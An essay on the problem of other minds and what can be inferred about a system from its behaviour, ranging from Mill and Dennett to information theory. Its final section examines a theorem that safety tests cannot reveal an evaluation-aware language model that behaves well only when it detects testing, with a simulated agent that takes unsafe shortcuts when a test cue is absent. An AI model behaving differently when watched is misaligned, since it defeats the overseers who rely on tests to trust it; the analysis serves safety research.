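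The view grew partly out of the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that other people have thoughts and feelings. A woman knows about her own toothache without watching herself, but she learns of her neighbour's from his groans and the way he holds his cheek. He could be faking or, more extremely, he and everyone else could be automata that feel nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* treats these as separate problems, because people deal with the first every day and only philosophers worry about the second.

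A wider interface would not obviously help with the second problem. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer concluded that telepathy was "no better than the telephone". If the woman felt a toothache whenever her neighbour had one, she would be feeling her own pain and would still have to infer his.

### Mill's argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in 1865. He knew from his own case that his feelings depended on his body and caused him to act in certain ways. Other people have similar bodies and act in similar ways, so he inferred that similar feelings link their bodies to their actions.

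Critics object that Mill generalised from one case. Someone who opens one box and finds machine A's switch might conclude that every box with a button and a lamp contains a switch, but the next box might not contain one. The philosopher John Wisdom compared Mill's argument to inferring, from lights behind the blinds and the clatter of cups, that the people across the street are having tea. *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a course handout, includes his remark that the inference would not persuade someone who had never left their own house.

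One case is sometimes enough to support a generalisation. A chemist can measure the melting point of a single pure sample of gallium and rely on the result, because she has good reason to expect samples of the same element to be alike. Benham argues in *Analogies and Other Minds* that analogies can be well suited to reasoning from a single instance, though he grants that Mill's argument has other difficulties. Alec Hyslop defended Mill's argument by relying on the principle that like causes have like effects. He rejected the principle that like effects have like causes, which Descartes' two clocks make doubtful. If certain states of Hyslop's body cause him pain, similar states of another person's body should cause pain too.

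This is a good argument about other people, but it relies on people having similar bodies as well as on how they behave. It gives much less support for attributing feelings to an octopus, and very little for attributing them to a machine that behaves like a person but has nothing like a brain.

Many philosophers now argue instead that other minds are the best explanation of other people's behaviour. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe, and Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that people have the same kind of reason to believe in one another's minds. The alternatives, such as God controlling everyone else's bodies, are far less plausible. But Pargetter, like Mill, treated a mind as a hidden cause that an observer infers from its effects. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that this picture gave rise to the problem of other minds in the first place.

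### Criteria and symptoms

In *The Blue Book*, which he dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. People learn the word "toothache" partly by seeing how someone with toothache behaves, for instance by holding his cheek. If someone then noticed that everyone with toothache had a red patch on the cheek, the patch would be a symptom, because it is evidence of toothache only if experience shows that the two go together. Holding one's cheek is a criterion, because its connection with toothache is part of what the word means. Nobody discovered that connection by comparing the behaviour with an independent record of who was in pain.

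If this is right, it makes little sense to wonder whether people who behave in this way ever have toothaches. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm used the idea against Mill's starting point, that people learn what pain is from their own case. Malcolm argued that this leads to the same position as that of the solipsist in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, who takes "pain" to mean "my pain" and so cannot form the thought that someone else is in pain. Wittgenstein also argued that a word for a purely private sensation would have no standard of correct use, since whatever seemed right to the speaker would be right.

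An actor can hold his cheek without having toothache, so defenders of criteria have had to say what a criterion proves. Crispin Wright thought that a criterion entitles an observer to say that a man is in pain as long as nothing counts against it, though new evidence may always overturn the claim. John McDowell thought that an actor only appears to meet the criterion, and that when the pain is real, an observer can simply see that the man is in pain. Both accounts mainly address the fear that everyone else is an automaton. They do not help a dentist decide whether her patient is faking, and McDowell accepted that she may be unable to tell real pain from faked pain.

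Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor raised a more general objection in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agreed that children do not learn about mental states by looking inward. But they thought a child might learn something more like a theory, in which thoughts and feelings explain what people do, and that the theory's simplicity and predictive success could justify using it. People learned the word "gold" from the colour and weight of a metal, but it names a substance with a particular kind of atom, which chemists identified much later. Similarly, people may learn "toothache" from behaviour and use it to name whatever bodily state causes that behaviour. Wittgenstein's distinction is a good reason to doubt that minds are wholly private, but it does not show that they are only patterns of behaviour.

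### Quine's translation manuals

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so she translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are parts of a rabbit, and the word might mean "attached rabbit part". She could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", but only if the words she used for "is the same as" do mean that. If they mean "belongs to the same animal as", the answer fits "attached rabbit part" equally well.

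Quine argued that by making such adjustments throughout, two linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers say or would say. He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is correct. With machines A and C there is such a fact, because the box holds either a switch or a ball. Quine thought that even a complete physical description of the speakers would not settle the translation. If he was right, a linguist who cannot find the one correct manual is not missing any fact.

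Donald Davidson accepted Quine's conclusion but thought it harmless. He compared the two translation manuals to two temperature scales, since 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett replied that two accounts of one person's mind can differ more seriously than that, and can even predict different actions. His reply depends on an unusual account of what a belief is.

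### Dennett's patterns

Dennett began with six pictures, each made of ten rows of 90 printed dots, in which bands of ten black dots alternated with bands of ten white ones. His program then changed some of the dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bands and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits, since each exception takes ten bits to locate. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the best possible code still needs only about 730 bits on average, but with half of them wrong, knowing about the bands saves nothing.

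Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Beliefs pass an informal version of this test. If someone throws a brick at a man, anybody can predict that he will duck from the fact that he sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit him. Predicting this from the light entering his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves would take an enormous calculation. Dennett calls prediction from beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and he thinks beliefs are real as long as such predictions remain as successful as they are.

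He also used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. In principle, someone could arrange a few trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. A person who could see every cell would know both the state and the mechanism completely, but if she did not realise that the cells were playing chess, she would have to calculate hundreds of thousands of ticks to predict the next move. A chess player who knew how to read the cells could often guess the move in her head. The first person lacks the explanation, although she can see all the evidence for it.

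Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if something in the brain had the same structure, like sentences written in an inner language. Dennett answered with another program, which scattered black dots around five centres, without sharp edges. It then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. Stripes with fairly clear edges emerged, although no step in the program drew an edge. Orderly behaviour could similarly come from many small processes in the brain, none of which looks like a belief. Dennett concluded that inner sentences were not the only possible explanation, but he did not claim to have refuted Fodor.

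Dennett's disagreement with Davidson concerns two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Both predict her actions well and dismiss their failures as noise. When their predictions differ, each is sometimes right, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve his account. For example, Brown may expect her to order steak when she orders lobster, but do better than Jones the next day. Dennett holds that no deeper fact determines which beliefs Ella really has. A close study of her brain might have predicted the lobster, but only by replacing talk of beliefs with a more detailed method.

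### What this implies about the button boxes

The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* mentions that Dennett sometimes took the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Someone might therefore say that when machine A's lamp is on, A believes that the number of presses is odd. This adds little, because A's full table has only four entries and talk of belief does not shorten it. But a holder of this view must say the same about C as about A. On this view, the two differ in their parts, and perhaps in the intrinsic natures of those parts, but not in anything worth calling a state of mind.

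Machine B, which stops lighting its lamp after 1,000 presses, illustrates another of Dennett's claims. He described two people who agree on everything a device will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. One person could call B an odd-or-even indicator that breaks down, and another could call it a counter that works perfectly, but both would make the same prediction about the lamp at every press. Dennett thought that in such cases there is no answer to which machine it really is. The builder's drawings would show what she intended, but they would not change either person's predictions.

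### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that he thought refuted any view of this kind. He used "intelligence" to mean simply having thought or reason. His standard for it required a system to be able to reply sensibly to anything someone might type, including remarks that nobody ever makes.

Block's machine meets the standard by looking up its replies. A large team first lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth,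 and so on. Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the team. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

This machine differs from Aunt Bertha more deeply than A differs from C, since A and C follow the same scheme of states and rules. But Block did not think that every such difference matters. He imagined Martians who talk and trade with people and enjoy human films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to refuse to call them intelligent. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible replies involve no intelligence.

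Defenders can point out that the machine cannot respond after the hour ends. Like machine B, it imitates another system for a fixed number of steps. The team could prepare a longer list, but every finite list ends. Block answered that people die, so they couldn't keep up a conversation for 500 years either. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. That reply succeeds only if a conversation could reveal some difference before the list runs out.

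The list would also be impossibly large. Block supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if the machine stored a single reply to each possible remark, so that only the questioner's 50 sentences varied, there would still be about 10<sup>750</sup> conversations. Block replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because his opponents were trying to say what intelligence is.

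This is a fair answer to someone who offers a definition, but it matters less to an observer who wants to know what is producing the replies. Nothing in the universe could hold the list, so an hour of varied and sensible conversation is excellent evidence that the replies do not come from one. A language model with billions of weights cannot store a separate reply to every possible prompt of even 20 tokens. This doesn't show that the model thinks, because a system might converse without thought in other ways. Block mentioned Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which posed as a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it produced a stock question about fathers. Block suggested that a modest list combined with such tricks might do as well in a long test as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention.

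Dennett responded by proposing a different definition, under which sensible replies show intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block said that this conceded the point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also doubted that Dennett could state the condition properly. Some version of the look-up machine might meet it if a system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, but if a system must avoid the explosion altogether, human brains might not qualify.

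Block then described a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a man's body and types whatever the man would have typed. The amount of computation need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the computer could satisfy Dennett's condition. Block thought that it would not be thinking, but he admitted that he had only sketched an argument for this. People who believe that a simulated brain could think will not share his intuition.

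Block was right that Dennett's change makes a system's inner workings relevant. Replies alone no longer settle whether the system is intelligent, so a person at the keyboard also needs some evidence about how it produces them. But Dennett need not accept that a mind is hidden behind those workings. He could still say that someone who knew what a system would do, and broadly how it did it, would know all there was to know about its beliefs. He could also still treat A and C alike, since a switch and a ball do the same job with the same two states.

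### Inputs that nobody has tried

Even if Dennett is right that a mind has nothing hidden beyond its pattern of behaviour, an engineer who has tested a new box many times still cannot rule out that it holds machine B. The pattern he means includes what a system would do in circumstances that have not arisen, and she has seen only a small part of it.

Dennett's tolerance of noise also suits some purposes better than others. A bettor predicting the next dot in a striped picture can make money even if a quarter of the dots break the pattern, because he can allow for the errors in his odds. Brown's account of Ella can likewise be good even if it sometimes gets her dinner wrong. But an engineer cannot average out her errors if a single one would be a disaster. "It never opens" is a short and almost always correct description of the combination lock. By Dennett's test it captures a real pattern,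 yet it is useless to someone who needs to know whether a combination exists.

Dennett himself granted that predictions from a system's physical details are more reliable than predictions from its design, which in turn are more reliable than predictions from its beliefs. The more reliable predictions require more calculation, usually too much to be practical, but they may be feasible for a small machine. An engineer who thinks B has no mind beyond its behaviour can still open the case, find the counter, and learn what will happen at press 1,001 before she reaches it.

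## What reasoning adds to perception

A camera pointed into machine B's open case receives the same light as the engineer. Both are observers because both register effects of the machine, but only the engineer can reason about those effects and work out what will happen at press 1,001.

In the *Monadology* (1714), the German philosopher Leibniz wrote that memory often imitates reason. A dog that has been hit with a stick howls and runs away when it sees one, because it remembers the pain. Leibniz thought that people do no better in three-quarters of their actions. He compared them to empirics, physicians who practiced without theory. Anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has is also an empiric, and only the astronomer judges by reason.

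Reasoning can predict exceptions to a pattern that an observer has always seen hold. In his *New Essays*, Leibniz pointed out that the Greeks and Romans had always seen day and night follow each other within 24 hours. They would have been wrong to expect this everywhere, as travellers to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya discovered. An astronomer could have predicted the long Arctic night without having seen it.

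Leibniz held that knowledge of necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, distinguishes reason. An astronomer could not predict the time of sunrise from those truths alone. Geometry connects the length of the day to the tilt of the Earth's axis, but she needs observations to learn the tilt itself.

Spinoza had claimed more for reason. He thought perception gives only inadequate knowledge of outside bodies, because an effect leaves out much of its cause. In the second part of the *Ethics* he made an exception for whatever all bodies share, such as taking up space and being able to move or rest. He argued that a shared feature is present as fully in a part as in the whole. When an outside body affects an observer, the feature is the same in that body, in the observer's body and in the effect, so the effect leaves none of it out. He added that whatever the mind deduces from adequate ideas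 is adequate too.

He also said that what is common to all things is not the essence of any one of them. So even if he was right, reason would give an observer general laws, not the contents of a particular box. Sharing a feature is also probably not enough to understand it. Human bodies obey quantum mechanics like everything else, yet physicists needed decades of experiments to find its laws.

### Thermostats and good regulators

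An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip made of two metals. As the room warms, one metal expands more than the other, which bends the strip and breaks the heater's circuit. Because the thermostat registers the temperature and responds usefully, some people credit it with some knowledge of the room, often appealing to a theorem from cybernetics.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator whose actions combine with the states of a system to produce outcomes. They called regulation successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability. If each outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy is −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

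Suppose that on a cold day a room reaches 10 degrees with the heating off and 20 with it on, while on a warm day it reaches 20 with the heating off and 30 with it on. A regulator that heats the room only on cold days keeps it at 20, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule like this one, with one action for each state of the system. If a regulator used two different actions in the same state and they led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring the action whose outcome was already more common. If both actions led to the same outcome, it could drop one without changing the result.

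Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system and hoped the theorem would become the basis for a "theoretical neurology". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objected that people who make a model usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from some information about them, and that the claim is false in that sense of the word. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) notes that the "model" is what reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and describes the result as almost trivial.

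The title is also stronger than the proof justifies. Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. For example, a regulator could toss a coin on cold days to choose between a gas heater and an equally good electric one. Low entropy does not make an outcome desirable either, since a regulator that held the room at 5 degrees all year would also score perfectly.

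Some writers still take the good regulator theorem at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that regulation does not imply consciousness, accepts that every good regulator contains a model and that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. The theorem supports only the claim that the simplest of the best thermostats would respond to each state of the room in a fixed way.

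A system can act before a disturbance does damage without reasoning about it. A thermostat responds only after the room has cooled, but a cow can respond to cold air before its brain cools, without inferring that it is about to get cold. Conant and Ashby described how, when ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood does.

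Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement that covers every good regulator. They ask whether an outside observer can consistently interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 22, and leaves it as it is at 21. Once the cycle is running, an observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 20 or 21 while the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 while it is off, because the temperature is always one of those two.

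These beliefs also change as they should. If the thermostat is on and "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21, a minute of heating should bring it to 21 or 22. A reading of 22 then rules out 21, and the thermostat switches off. The off state corresponds to the belief "21 or 22", which is vaguer than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit a regulator to forget. They proved that a system can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen range indefinitely if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change in this way and always imply that the goal is met.

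By this standard, even a doorstop has beliefs. It has only one state, so its single belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues do not think that belief is worth taking seriously. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that change a great deal with the evidence. On this account, a thermostat differs from a detective in how much its internal state varies with what it registers. Leibniz's sharp distinction between memory and reason then becomes a matter of degree, at least for regulation. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the interpretation belongs partly to the observer who makes it, and that other interpretations of the same system are usually possible.

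### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the broader claim that any system that maintains itself must behave as though it were keeping its free energy low. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising the system's sensory inputs are. Friston's account of inference relies on the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities.

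*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains Markov blankets with an adapted version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge may set off the alarm, and a neighbour, Gloria, may phone when she hears it. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about the movement from Gloria's call. The surge belongs in the blanket because an alarm is weaker evidence of movement if there was also a surge.

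Friston applies the same mathematics to the boundary of a cell or an animal. Sensory states carry influences inwards, active states carry them outwards, and together they separate internal states from external ones. If internal and external states vary together in the right way, a scientist can read each internal state as an estimate of what is outside, much as the bend in a thermostat's strip can be read as an estimate of the temperature. Friston describes the internal states as inferring the external ones.

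Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses two kinds of blanket. Pearl's blanket is a feature of a diagram that somebody has drawn. If they add a broken window to the diagram between the burglar and the movement, the burglar drops out of the blanket, although nothing in the house has changed. Friston's blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues say that the success of the mathematics cannot show where such boundaries lie without further philosophical premises.

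Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) replied in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that treating a Markov blanket as a useful tool and treating it as part of the world lie on a continuum. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, holds that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head. A continuum seems a fair description of scientific models in general, but anyone who claims that a particular boundary is real still needs evidence for it, and calling the process inside it "inference" does not give the system any ability that the thermostat lacked.

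### What reasoning cannot get from a record

If an internal state gets all its information about the outside through a boundary, it cannot contain more of that information than the boundary carries. The same limit applies to conclusions a person draws from a record, however clever she is.

Information theorists write I(X; Y) for the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the machine in a box, Y the record of its lamp, and Z whatever an observer concludes from the record. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

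I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, we can add up the information in Y and Z together in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The bar means "once we know". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who has the record learns nothing more about the machine from a conclusion drawn from that record. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

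Suppose an observer knows that her box holds one of three machines. A uses a switch to alternate forever, C uses a ball to do the same, and B stops after 1,000 presses. From what she knows of the factory, she gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. She revises these by Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely that machine was to produce what she saw, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

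| Machine | At the start | After 1,000 presses | After the lamp lights at press 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first 1,000 presses don't change her probabilities, because all three machines were certain to produce the same results. Press 1,001 rules out B if the lamp lights and proves that the box holds B if it doesn't. Once B is ruled out, the probabilities of A and C stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however many more times she presses.

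She began with about 1.30 bits of uncertainty. Press 1,001 removes 0.47 bits on average, and the remaining 0.83 is all about whether the box holds A or C. A second observer who had started with 0.3 for A and 0.6 for C would finish with the reverse of her odds. Neither would have made a mistake, and they would never come to agree by pressing the button more.

The calculation also assumes that the box holds one of the three machines. If it holds a fourth that nobody has thought of, applying Bayes' rule will never identify it. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suspects that people face this problem in general. Because brains use a lot of energy, he expects natural selection to have given people little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna, and not enough for a science that covers all of reality. But the same reasoning would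 have predicted that people could not discover particle physics, and Wolpert himself is puzzled that they did. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a reasoner can weigh only the hypotheses it can form.

### Choosing tests and using background knowledge

The inequality limits what an observer can learn from a given record, but she can also collect a different one. If she knows that C contains a steel ball, she can tilt the box and listen for it. Once she has ruled out B, a tilt that reliably reveals whether the ball is there gives her 0.92 bits, more than all the button presses combined.

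Reasoning can reduce the number of tests an observer needs, but it isn't strictly necessary, since a machine that shook, heated and weighed every box by routine would also find the ball. Reasoning saves many tests when the observer knows enough to see which test would separate the remaining possibilities. With a silent combination lock, it may save none, because every untried combination seems equally likely to work.

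Background knowledge also determines what an observation is about. Fields (2012), in *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?*, criticised physicists for treating the observer as merely a point of view. A person who reads a voltmeter has to distinguish it from everything else in the room and recognise it again the next day. Fields argued that this requires prior information because, by Moore's theorem, an observer cannot identify the source of a finite series of readings from the readings alone. A thermostat can do without such knowledge only because its builder chose where to put it and what to connect it to.

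Reasoners also tend to prefer simple hypotheses, and this preference can make a long run of uneventful presses evidence that a box will always behave like A. Suppose an observer gives a probability of one half to boxes that behave like A forever. She divides the other half among boxes that first depart from A at press 1, press 2 and so on. Later presses generally take longer to describe, so she gives press n a share of 1/(n(n + 1)) of that half. After N presses without a surprise, the probability that the box will behave like A forever is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After 1,000 presses, this is about 99.9 per cent.

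Here the presses are evidence because each one could have exposed a different machine, whereas in the example with three machines, no press before the 1,001st could expose anything. Her confidence is only as reliable as the shares she started with. A bomb-disposal officer who knows that people like to set counters to round numbers should be more worried at press 1,000 than at press 987. No preference for early failures over late ones will help her tell A from C.

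### Information that only some observers can use

Wolpert describes a scientist whose video camera records a tree falling in a forest, but the recording is encrypted and the scientist cannot decrypt it. He says the scientist does not observe the fall by watching the video, even though the image on the screen depends on what happened to the tree. His definition of an inference device also covers hardware with no scientist present, so he does not limit observation to people.

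Leibniz similarly held that everything that happens in the universe affects every body, so someone who could see everything could read the whole universe in any part of it. But he thought a soul can read in itself only what it represents distinctly.

Whether the encrypted video contains information about the tree depends on the key. If the key is random, used only once and as long as the recording, the encrypted version is equally consistent with every film of that length, so reasoning cannot help. Ordinary encryption uses a much shorter key, perhaps 256 bits. Only one of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys is likely to produce a film of a forest, so an observer with unlimited time could recover the footage of the fall. By the usual measure, the encrypted recording contains nearly all the information that the original did, although a real scientist can use none of it.

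Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that takes this into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Write H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) for the smallest average error, in bits, that any of those rules achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y) for the smallest error without X. The usable information that X gives about Y is

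H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals the ordinary I(X; Y). For a more limited observer it can be much smaller, and processing can then increase it. Suppose a box has two lamps, each lit half the time independently of the other, and a hidden switch that is on when exactly one lamp is lit. The two lamps together determine the switch, so they carry one bit about it. An observer that can only give each lamp a weight and base its prediction on the sum does no better than guessing. If a helper replaces the two lamps with one that lights when they would have differed, the same observer gets the full bit.

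The helper has not broken the data-processing inequality, which concerns observers who can use any rule. But any real observer can gain as much from working something out as from seeing something new. Turing's programme on the Manchester computer is an example. If each of its 1,000 units of storage held one binary digit, it was one of at most 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, possible programmes. A reply of sixteen figures carries up to 53 bits, so about 20 replies might be enough in principle to single it out, but checking the candidates one by one would be hopeless.

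Later work has refined the measure. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended it from whole datasets to single examples, so researchers can measure how hard one example is for a given type of model. Marc Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in data into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that looks random to it. To such an observer, the replies of a programme like Turing's would look almost entirely random, although a short set of instructions produced them.

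### When the observed system also reasons

People, unlike boxes, try to work out what their observer expects, and this can make them hard to predict even for someone who reasons perfectly.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) studied two players who repeatedly play games such as matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The payoffs differ from the standard ones by small random amounts, and each player knows only his own. Both remember every round, predict each other by any method they like, and choose the best reply to their predictions. Foster and Young proved that in some games of this kind the players cannot both learn to predict each other, even approximately.

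The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the next round and base their predictions only on past play. A player is indifferent between heads and tails only if the probability he assigns to the other player choosing heads equals one exact number, which depends on his own private payoffs. The chance of his prediction equaling that number is zero, so in every round he prefers one side and plays it. If both players predicted well, the one who wants to match would foresee the other's choice and copy it, while the other would foresee this and do the opposite. Both can't succeed, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

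Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs are broad enough to allow for what the other will actually do. Foster and Young's players can't all have such beliefs. In 2003, Foster and Young showed that a small departure from perfect rationality removes much of the difficulty. Players can predict each other well most of the time if they test their hypotheses about each other, replace those that fail, and choose replies that are only nearly the best. A spectator whose guesses the players never see doesn't affect their play by guessing, but she still has to learn how each of them thinks.

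Predicting what people will do is different from finding out what they want. Suppose a man loses at chess to his daughter every Sunday. He may want to win but play badly, he may want to lose and be good at losing on purpose, or he may have no preference and move from habit. All three accounts can fit every move he makes and every move he would make in any other position.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an account of behaviour into a set of preferences and a planner, a procedure that turns preferences into actions. For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner turns those preferences into that behaviour. An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is can therefore attribute any preferences to them.

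Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple hypotheses does not help here, although it did with the uneventful presses. An observer with a description of everything the man would do can add a sentence saying that he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly that, or that he is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. Either account is only slightly longer than the description of his behaviour. No correct account can be much shorter, because a preference and a planner together reproduce that behaviour. The account that most people would call true is probably longer, since it has to list both what he wants and how he falls short.

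Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer can infer preferences only with what they called normative assumptions, such as that people who express regret have usually made a mistake. People share many of these assumptions and understand one another fairly well with them, so a critic can object that the theorem describes a problem nobody has in practice. That objection is fair in the case of the daughter, who has known her father all her life, but weaker for an observer that does not share human assumptions and cannot get them from the data.

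Another reply is to learn the planner from cases where the preferences are already known, then apply it elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Learning how an agent planned could give better estimates of its preferences than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The method also needs some preferences to be known at the start, so it still relies on assumptions made earlier to identify them.

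A follower of Dennett could answer that if two accounts agree on everything the man does and would do, there is no further fact about what he wants. This is harder to accept for someone who wants to help him. He would welcome a chess lesson and play differently afterwards if he is trying to win, but would use the lesson to help him lose if that is his aim. His daughter could offer him a lesson and see what happens, or ask him what he wants, but she would still have to assume something about how his words and actions are connected to his wishes.

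## What a language model's outputs reveal

Anyone can ask a language model what it would do in some situation, but the answer is one more output. The same is true when the daughter asks her father whether he wants to win at chess. Besides a model's ordinary replies, outsiders can often read its descriptions of itself and the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers use all three to judge whether a model is safe to release.

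### A theorem about passing tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026) asked in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* whether passing safety tests can show that a model is aligned, meaning it behaves as its designers intend in every situation.

The paper's definitions resemble Moore's. An interaction history is a finite sequence of inputs and replies. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure that can produce only a finite set of histories, H<sub>E</sub>. A hypothesis θ fully describes the model's behavior by assigning a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h, z) to each reply a, given the history so far, h, and any other signal the model receives, z, such as the instructions that precede a conversation. A model is evaluation-aware if its replies depend on a signal that carries some information about whether it is being tested. "Normative indistinguishability" arises when two different hypotheses about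 a model's alignment assign the same probability to every possible set of test results.

The theorem has three assumptions.

1. The tester sees the model's behaviour only on the histories in H<sub>E</sub>.
2. The model's replies may depend on z.
3. Two hypotheses agree on every history in H<sub>E</sub> but differ on some others.

It concludes that no test in regime E can distinguish these two hypotheses. The probability of a whole test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's replies, averaged over z. Both hypotheses give each reply the same probability, so they also give the whole conversation the same probability.

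The proof is valid, but its third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and it doesn't need the second. Machine B doesn't detect tests, yet nobody can tell it from A in a test of 1,000 presses. Moore's theorem is stronger in one respect, because Moore proved that the second machine exists, while Santos-Grueiro assumes it.

The paper's main addition is the idea that a model's behaviour might change exactly where testing stops. Machine B departs from A at a fixed press, so a tester who keeps pressing will find the difference. But if a model can recognise tests, more tests of the same kind may never reveal how it behaves outside them. Random checks also lose much of their value, because they are evidence only about inputs chosen in the same way, and inputs that the model can tell apart from the checks were chosen differently.

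Santos-Grueiro illustrated this with two simulated agents that had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Every test map had blue guardrails, but only half of the later maps did. The first agent always took the safe path, while the second took a shortcut whenever the guardrails were missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. On the later maps, their failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent respectively. The second agent responded only to a colour that happened to go with testing, and had no concept of a test. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few maps would have caught it immediately.

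The paper also limits how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let R be the setting, with tests and real use equally likely, and let Z be everything the model can observe. By the data-processing inequality, the model's replies cannot carry more information about R than Z does. It follows that the probability of any kind of reply can differ between the two settings by at most

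√(2 I(Z; R)),

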